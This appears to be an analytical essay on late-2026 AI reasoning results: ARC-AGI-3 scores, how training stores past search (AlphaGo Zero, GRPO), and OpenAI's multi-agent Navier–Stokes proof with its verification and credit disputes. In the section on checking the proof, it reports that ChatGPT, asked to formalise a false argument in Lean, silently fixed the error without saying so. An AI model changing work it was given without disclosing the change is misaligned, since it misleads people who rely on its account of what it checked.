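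Spending also differed. Astra's runs greatly exceeded ARC Prize's limit of $10,000 per run. However, Astra's best Standard run was also its cheapest, so extra spending doesn't seem to explain its score. ARC Prize reports single runs, not averages, which makes the smallest scores hard to rank but matters little for a jump from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The comparison between Sol and Opus 5 is the most doubtful. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features of Claude's. Comparing Sol with Astra avoids most of this problem, since OpenAI made both. With reasoning kept and the conversation compacted, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on the semi-private ones. In the official harness, Sol had done better on the public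 games than on the semi-private ones, so the difference in games favors Sol, if anything.

Replays of one game, in which the pieces move as mirror images of each other, show some of what changed. Opus 4.7 needed 136 moves to get through the first level and never put the rule into words. Opus 4.8 worked out the reflection by the fifth frame, so it needed less search and finished in 24 moves. The new prompt is unlikely to explain the difference, because Anthropic's models had already been writing out their thoughts. Opus 4.8 still had serious weaknesses. In another game it cleared three levels, then spent about 490 moves on the fourth, going through five theories that contradicted one another.

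ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the earlier failure more generally. The models could identify which action had caused a change but didn't turn that observation into a rule for the whole game.

Astra is much better than Sol at playing unfamiliar games, but the improvement isn't uniform across tasks. TNW reports that Astra scored 67 on a coding index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, level with Opus 5 and Fable 5 and behind Fable 5.1, which scored 70. Astra also did worse than its predecessor on tests of banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning.

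### How training stores past search

The equal-resources test equalises only what the models have while solving the problem, so one model may still owe its lead to a huge search that its developer ran during training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes the clearest example, AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games.

Its network looked at a board and produced two outputs: a probability for each possible move, *p*, and an estimate of who would win, *v*. At first both were worthless. In each position the program then ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which the network guided towards promising moves. The moves that the search examined most often formed a second set of probabilities, π, which was usually better than the network's own. After the game, the program adjusted the network to reduce

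$$L = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where *z* is the actual result and *a* runs over the possible moves. (This leaves out a standard term that keeps the weights small.) The first part makes the network better at predicting winners. The second makes its immediate choice of move resemble the choice it would have reached after 1,600 simulations. The improved network then guides a better search, which gives it a better target to copy.

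In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. At around 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is about 1.6 trillion simulations. A network that DeepMind trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day.

DeepMind also tested a larger version with and without search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network simply played the move it rated highest. If the Elo formula still holds across a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Even without search, though, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program rated 3,144, which had used a great deal of search to beat the European champion 5–0.

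If AlphaGo Zero's trained network and an untrained one had equal search budgets, the trained network would win every game. The whole difference would be due to model quality, but that quality came from search during training, not from human knowledge beyond the rules of Go and the design of the program. Similarly, Astra's advantage on problem 74 may come partly from what it learned by attempting many other problems in training.

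### New solutions or likelier ones

Developers train language models in a broadly similar way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In a common version called GRPO, which *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses for mathematics, each attempt in a group gets an advantage of

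$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the rewards. With 16 attempts and a success rate of one in a thousand, this happens about 98% of the time.

A program that learns Go by playing itself always has wins to learn from, because its opponent is as strong as it is and one side wins every game, however badly both play. A model that can't yet solve an open conjecture has no such successes to learn from.

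*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, using pass@k with large numbers of attempts, to test whether the training adds any ability the model didn't already have. According to the summary in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training often improved the score on a single attempt but did not increase, and sometimes reduced, the range of problems the model could solve in many attempts.

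An invented example shows how both can happen at once:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | nearly 100% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 55% |

Training made the model seven times as good on a single attempt. But it reinforced the approach that worked on A so heavily that the rare approach needed for B almost disappeared. With 1,000 attempts and a reliable verifier, the untrained model would do better. If most reinforcement learning worked like this, much of what people call better thinking would be the stored results of search, because a user could get the same solutions by sampling the older model many more times.

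The evidence is weaker when only final answers are checked. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics contest often used to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 tries. With large values of *k*, the untrained model can therefore get credit for problems it only guessed. This doesn't refute the result, since Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is much less likely to pass the tests.

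Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported the opposite result. It trained a small model for much longer on a wider variety of tasks and found improvements even on problems that the original model had failed in every attempt. Research in 2026 hasn't settled the matter. The current version of *Thinking Sparks!* cites Morris and colleagues (2026) as evidence that training mostly activates or rearranges abilities the model already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on simple steps it can already do lets it put together long solutions it couldn't produce before.

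Suppose a problem needs ten steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten million attempts. But it succeeds at single steps often enough to learn them from easier problems. If practice raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* likewise argues that rewards need some outside structure before they become informative, which a well-chosen sequence of problems could provide.

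Whether the model in this example gained a new solution or became more likely to find an existing one depends on the budget, as with NOVA's exploration barrier. I therefore think much of this dispute is about how many attempts to allow before calling a solution out of reach. The remaining empirical question is how often training produces an increase this large. Most of these experiments used small models, which may be a poor guide to Astra.

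Giving Sol 1,000 attempts at Erdős problem 74 could help show whether Sol can also solve it, only less often than Astra. A few successes would suggest that Astra's advantage on that problem is mostly a higher success rate. At $300 each, the attempts would cost $300,000, more than Epoch AI's entire set of runs. Even if every attempt failed, Sol's success rate could still be one in several thousand.

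### How much experience a new skill takes

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that high skill is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights and averages, his formula amounts to

$$\text{intelligence} \sim \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

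Priors are what the system has before it starts the task, and experience is what it gains by practising. On this definition, someone who learns a game in ten minutes is more intelligent than a program that reaches the same level after a million games.

ARC Prize found that on ARC-AGI-3, Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. People had long been far ahead on this measure, and ARC Prize had expected them to stay ahead even after AI systems could finish the games. Once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better.

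The games are short and deterministic, each with a definite goal, so they leave out much of what people learn in life. Astra also needed less experience of each game than a person, but making use of that experience cost much more. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. Astra's maximum-effort run in the Provider Adapter cost about $17,300, or around $315 per game if the set still had the 55 games it had in June.

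People may still lead by a wide margin if we count everything a system learned before the game began. A large model trains on thousands of times as much text as anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether we count this training as experience or as priors makes little difference, because both are in the denominator of Chollet's formula. The comparison is unfair to the models in one way, because people are born with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how to convert that into tokens.

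People also remember what they learn, whereas a model has to learn the same game again next time unless its harness saved its notes. Chollet's measure doesn't capture this difference well when each test covers only one game.

### Finding a rule and using it

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover how something works and then build with it. The agents use redstone, the material for electrical circuits in the video game Minecraft. An agent has to build a circuit that lights lamps in a given pattern, such as all at once or in a timed sequence. It can press the circuit's button, watch what happens and change the design before a program tests the result.

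Lighting more lamps requires more knowledge of redstone. A redstone signal starts at strength 15 and loses one unit per block, so a simple wire stops working over longer distances. Repeaters restore the signal, but each adds a delay, so lamps on branches with different numbers of repeaters will light at different times. Language models learn the basic rules of Minecraft in training, but they are unreliable on details like these, which also vary between editions.

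GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all ran in Claude Code, and all succeeded on about 26% of the tasks. Here equal resources produced no clear difference between the leading models of late 2025. Zhou and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| What Gemini 3 Pro had | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Code only | 26.0% |
| Hints about what it needed to find out | 52.5% |
| The hints and a "scientist" helper agent | 64.0% |

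The hints doubled the success rate, although they only named a topic, such as the direction in which signals flow, and didn't give the answer. Apparently Gemini could often find the missing fact by experiment once it knew which fact was missing. The helper agent added another 11.5 points by writing down hypotheses, changing one thing at a time and repeating each experiment three times. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining 36% of failures to difficulty in applying knowledge, but that category contains every failure that the other kinds of help didn't fix.

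These gains depend on the order in which Zhou and colleagues added the help, for the same reason that the credit for search and tools did. A hint also serves as a reminder to experiment, which may account for part of the 26.5-point gain. The models are about a year old, and others released in the following months also scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Astra now mostly succeeds on that benchmark, where it has to work out for itself what information it lacks. Newer models would therefore probably do better in Minecraft too, though redstone also requires careful construction after the discovery.

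In mathematics, the missing piece is often a lemma, an intermediate statement that makes the rest of the proof possible. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that the statements of crucial lemmas are often much harder to discover than to prove. Astra had to find its own lemmas for all five Erdős problems it solved.

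## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 as a test case

The Erdős benchmark tested five models on the same problems, with the same harness and nearly the same budget. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had no such controls and succeeded once, using a combination of an unreleased model, about 10,000 agents, decades of published mathematics, software tools and human advice. We can still learn something from it because OpenAI published figures for the search and two mathematicians were working on a closely related problem at the same time.

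### What the agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and *f* an outside force, they are

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side is the sum of the pressure, the friction and the outside force. The second equation says that the fluid can't be compressed. Nobody knew whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statement A says that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth in infinite space,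 and B says the same for a box that repeats in every direction. C and D say that blowup can happen in those two settings if a smooth outside force is allowed.

The first equation can be used to calculate the force needed to produce any flow that blows up, but that force normally blows up too. In OpenAI's solution, the fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming longer and thinner as it speeds up. The terms for acceleration, pressure and friction become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force left over stays smooth. This establishes C and D, which is enough to resolve Clay's problem. It doesn't refute A or B, because a fluid might need an outside force to blow up.

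### How far mathematicians have checked it

By early December 2026, mathematicians had good reason to believe the theorem but were still working through the argument. OpenAI released both a written paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they don't match.

Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simple example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, because it equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof that used (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead, and asked for that argument in Lean. ChatGPT corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted it, but the original argument was still wrong.

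One estimate in OpenAI's paper controls a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the corresponding Lean estimate requires five. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound on the pressure by a substantially different method. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

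The mismatch also affects who gets credit. GPT-6 Astra, not the internal model, formalised the proof, in 17 hours. If it replaced some of the arguments, it was doing mathematics of its own as well as checking. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper, and concludes that AI cut the hours needed by four orders of magnitude. His estimate relies on a guess of 800 hours per page, and his conclusion compares hours of human labour with hours on the clock. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many copies of Astra were working during those 17 hours.

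The proof can't win a Millennium Prize soon. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the proof in the week of its release, Clay couldn't consider it before September 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the money. In The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, Clay's president, Martin Bridson, says that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided what to do. He was discussing a different Millennium problem, but the difficulty is the same for Navier–Stokes.

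### Eighty-eight hours

OpenAI began training the internal model on 28 August. On Tuesday 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they decided to try the model on all the open ones and a few other problems. The agents worked in groups and could send messages within their group, run code and read a cached copy of the internet.

The researchers asked some groups to prove A or B and others to prove C or D. Kitcher thought human scientists would have trouble choosing this division of labour for themselves. Diego Córdoba, a mathematician in Madrid, told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed Navier–Stokes could blow up. A community following its own best guess would therefore have put nearly everyone to work on A or B.

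Other groups got easier problems. One was about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler flow can blow up with no outside force. This surprised the researchers, who decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler proof.

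The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and included them in new prompts for the others. With this guidance, a group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on Saturday 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. By then a further-trained version of the model had replaced the original.

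OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes. If all of this came from the winning group, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or roughly three an hour. Each agent therefore wrote about 48,000 tokens between messages, the length of a short book. These attempts were longer than the 10-million-token runs in the AI Security Institute's FrontierMath tests, and the agents spent most of their effort working alone.

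People, rather than the agents, picked the problems, split up the four statements, moved resources after the Euler result and decided when ideas should pass between groups. The rumour may have mattered too, although it was wrong in its details. A laboratory that thinks a problem has a 1% chance of being solved this year is unlikely to spend millions of dollars on it, but it might if it believes a rival has just solved it. The rumour contained no mathematics, so it probably did more to start the search than to guide it.

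### Layers upon layers

The strategy came largely from Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most specialists had followed Thomas Hou and Guo Luo, who in 2013 used computer simulations to find a likely blowup for the Euler equations inside a cylinder. In his 2021 dissertation, Martínez-Zoroa developed methods that needed no computer. By 2023 he and Córdoba had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough outside force. The Clay problem requires a smooth force.

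In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, explains the idea by writing any such equation as *N*(*u*) = *f*, where *u* is the flow and *f* the force. Suppose we already have a gentle flow, *u*<sub>lo</sub>. We add a correction with much finer ripples, *u*<sub>hi</sub>, chosen so that

$$N(u_{lo} + u_{hi}) - N(u_{lo}) \approx 0$$

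Because the difference is close to zero, the correction needs very little extra force. The combined flow then becomes the starting point for a finer correction. This repeats without end, and each new layer appears closer to the moment of blowup. In a shorter post, Tao (2026) adds that the existing flow amplifies each new set of ripples exponentially, while the ripples hardly affect that flow.

The difficulty is to keep the total force smooth. Suppose the ripples in layer *n* have frequency λ<sub>n</sub> and need an extra force of size *a*<sub>n</sub>. Taking a derivative multiplies the size by about λ<sub>n</sub>, so the *k*th derivative of the total force can be as large as

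$$\sum_n a_n \lambda_n^k$$

If *a*<sub>n</sub> is λ<sub>n</sub> to the power −3 and the frequency doubles with every layer, this sum is finite for the first and second derivatives. For the third, every term equals 1, so the sum is infinite. A force is smooth only if all its derivatives are finite, so the extra forces must shrink faster than any negative power of the frequency. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had achieved this for a simpler equation for fluid in a porous material, but not for Euler or Navier–Stokes.

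The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on recent Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) says that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to the work of Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, which the OpenAI paper cites. Much of the plan therefore came from existing knowledge, but the agents found a way to carry it out with a smooth force, which experts had sought without success. OpenAI hasn't explained whether the agents remembered the strategy from training, found it in the cached internet or worked it out themselves.

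OpenAI used about 300 billion tokens across everything it tried that week, including about 170 billion on problems other than Navier–Stokes. It reported no solution to another Millennium problem from that effort. The comparison with Navier–Stokes is unfair, because the other problems had to share those tokens and agents stopped working on them partway through. But it suggests that a large search with this model succeeded where people had already done preparatory work.

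OpenAI's next Millennium result fits the same pattern. In October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound foundations. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten saw no obvious obstacle to Balaban's programme except its great complexity, and believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished it by the 1990s. In his view, the programme lacked workers more than ideas. Witten thinks the second half of the problem, the mass gap, has no comparable earlier work to build on and is "pretty far off". If AI solved the mass gap in the next year or two, it would be much harder to explain the result by the number of AI workers and the knowledge they inherited.

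### 440 years, 5,400 years or 50

It is tempting to express the Navier–Stokes run as an amount of human work. The answer depends on the unit:

| What we count | Calculation | Working years of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 10,000 agents × 88 hours | 440 |
| Text | 130 billion tokens at 12,000 an hour | 5,400 |
| Money | $5 million at $100,000 a year | 50 |

Twelve thousand tokens an hour is about the pace of ordinary speech. The money row is the least precise, because both the $5 million and the salary are assumptions. Quanta Magazine reports an estimate of "several million dollars" from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck.

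The first two rows differ twelvefold because the agents wrote faster than people talk. They wrote 130 billion tokens in 880,000 agent-hours, which is about 148,000 tokens an hour, or 41 a second. If OpenAI had used chips twice as fast, the agents would have written the same text in half the running time, or 220 years' worth.

The figure of 440 years is also an upper limit for the winning group. OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes only after the Euler result, which took 50 hours. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, and the winning group reached full size only after they finished, it ran at full size for 38 hours and did about 190 years of work.

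These numbers don't measure thought. Ten thousand copies of one model will have repeated much of each other's work, and the tokens include code, abandoned drafts and messages. People do much of their thinking without words, and a mathematician may spend a day on a single line. So we can't conclude that the Navier–Stokes problem needed 440 years of thinking, or that 440 mathematicians could have solved it in a year.

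The Euler run is more revealing because it was small. A hundred agents worked for 50 hours, which is 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years for one person. Specialists had spent far more time than that on this famous problem. "Brute force" is a poor description of a search this size, unless it refers to the training that came before. However, OpenAI hasn't published the run's token count or said how many other groups tried the problem and failed.

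### Two mathematicians and their models

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa programme for about a year. Buckmaster describes it as a personal collaboration that did not involve their employers. They used several AI models, including Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol. Progress was slow until August 2026, when they proved blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids that move because of differences in density. Lean verified the Euler proof on 22 August. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes with weaker viscosity.

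Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that completing the remaining steps, including Navier–Stokes, now looked very feasible in the near future. He had seen Buckmaster's statement, which mentioned OpenAI's claim, so his forecast wasn't entirely independent. It still suggests that two experts using models available to others had come close to the result without 10,000 agents.

OpenAI's internal model proved a stronger Euler theorem than Buckmaster and Alpöge did, and in much less time. It proved blowup without any force, which is harder than proving blowup with a smooth force, since zero is a smooth force. This took the model about two days, while the two men had spent most of a year reaching the easier theorem. The better model probably explains some of the difference, but OpenAI also had around 100 agents working without a break. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent part of their time on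 the literature and on other equations, and for much of the year they had only older models. Their sudden progress in August could have come from better models or from what they had learned in the months before.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have overtaken OpenAI. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that they had produced, again with heavy use of AI, a proof that solutions to Navier–Stokes can blow up, or lose their smoothness, with no outside force. If the proof is right, it settles a question that OpenAI's theorem left open. They took a different route from OpenAI, first building an approximate solution by computer, one that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then proving that an exact solution lies close to it. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve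 their hardest problems* noted that nobody outside the team had reported checking that the Lean statement was the right one, and that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate on which the proof depends.

Two people working with AI apparently went further on this problem than OpenAI's 10,000 agents had. That is evidence for the value of human direction, but only weak evidence against the value of search, because the pair had two more months, could read OpenAI's proof, and may have used newer models and a great deal of computation.

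### Who deserves the credit

Buckmaster and OpenAI agree that OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour, which the company later traced to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Scientific American quotes Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI sent its first prompt "after information about our work had reached OpenAI". He found it suspicious that the company had solved the problem with an outside force, because hardly anyone else was trying that approach. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, and Buckmaster says he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions. But he has said that he doesn't know whether anyone used their data and isn't accusing anyone. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, the pair also allege that an OpenAI representative made threats to keep them from going public.

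Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It points out that the proofs differ significantly. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and says it offered them a joint announcement. It says it can't rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

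The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes the offer as a sign that OpenAI didn't consider the allegation baseless. That inference is weak, because OpenAI dates the offer to 6 September, the day before Buckmaster went public. The article is right that a Lean proof can't settle where the ideas came from.

The dispute matters beyond fairness because, if drafts of the pair's arguments reached the model through training, some of what looks like better thinking would be the recent work of two people. OpenAI's choice of statements is only mild evidence that this happened, since the company assigned all four and the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were public. Outsiders can't check either account without the model's training data.

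A clause in Clay's rules, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon, lets Clay recognise prior work in the prize citation or recommend including its author in the award. theHigherGeometer imagines the whole prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since Clay can't give it to an AI.

### Hundreds of smaller results

In October, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts described earlier, apparently produced by a version of the same model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".

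OpenAI's figure of three hours of computation per solution found is hard to compare exactly with the Navier–Stokes run, because an hour of computation may not mean an hour of one agent's time. But even if each solution took 1,000 agents three hours, the total would be 3,000 agent-hours, less than 1/290 of the earlier maximum. Most of the new results therefore came from much smaller searches.

This counts against the view that AI's successes on open problems depend on enormous searches. But the October problems were easier on average, and the model presumably failed on most of those it tried. Navier–Stokes may have been much further from what one agent could do.

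### What mathematicians learned

Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled by the solution and that its heroes were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to do it themselves. The European Mathematical Society called the result a milestone and its speed remarkable, but worried that other mathematicians couldn't use the model.

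A panel in Heidelberg a week later was more divided. Michael Harris of Columbia University accused AI companies of "predatory behavior". Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who had joined OpenAI as a safety researcher in July, thought the argument about conduct was distracting from the main news, that AI had solved a Millennium problem. He has an interest in the company, but his objection is reasonable, because the agents' achievement doesn't depend on how OpenAI treated its rivals.

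Tao sees solving such problems as only a proxy for the real goal, which is mathematical understanding. By that standard the proof had achieved little by November, when mathematicians were still trying to follow it. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job. In the past, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so they usually learned why a theorem was true while confirming it. With Lean, they can confirm a theorem without learning why it is true.

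The lack of understanding also limits what anyone can say about the agents' thinking. Experts can recognise the inherited strategy in the proof, but until they have understood the rest, they can't tell whether the agents kept the force smooth through a new idea or a very long series of routine adjustments to old ones.

### Experiments that nobody has published

OpenAI describes the internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" but hasn't shown what Astra would have done with the same 10,000 agents. These experiments would help to separate the causes:

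| Change to the run | What it would test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the internal model with Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol | The model | Neither may have seen the proof |
| Use one agent, then 100, then 1,000 | The size of the search | Small runs may need more time |
| Block all messages between agents | Communication | The researchers must stop passing on ideas too |
| Remove the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa from the cached internet | Access to the literature | The model may remember them from training |
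| Take away code | Tools | None |
| Give only Clay's problem statement | Human direction | None |

As of early December 2026, neither OpenAI nor anyone else had published any of them. Only OpenAI can run most of them, since nobody else has the model. OpenAI would also need a copy of the model saved in early September, before the proof entered the training data.

Each version would need several runs, because a single success could come from a system that nearly always succeeds or from one that succeeds one time in twenty. At $5 million a run, ten runs each of the original and six altered versions would cost $350 million. A thorough study would also test combinations of alterations, because the causes interact.

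The Euler problem would be a much cheaper choice. At the same price per agent-hour, a run of 100 agents for 50 hours would cost about $28,000. All 70 runs would cost about $2 million, less than OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes in one week.
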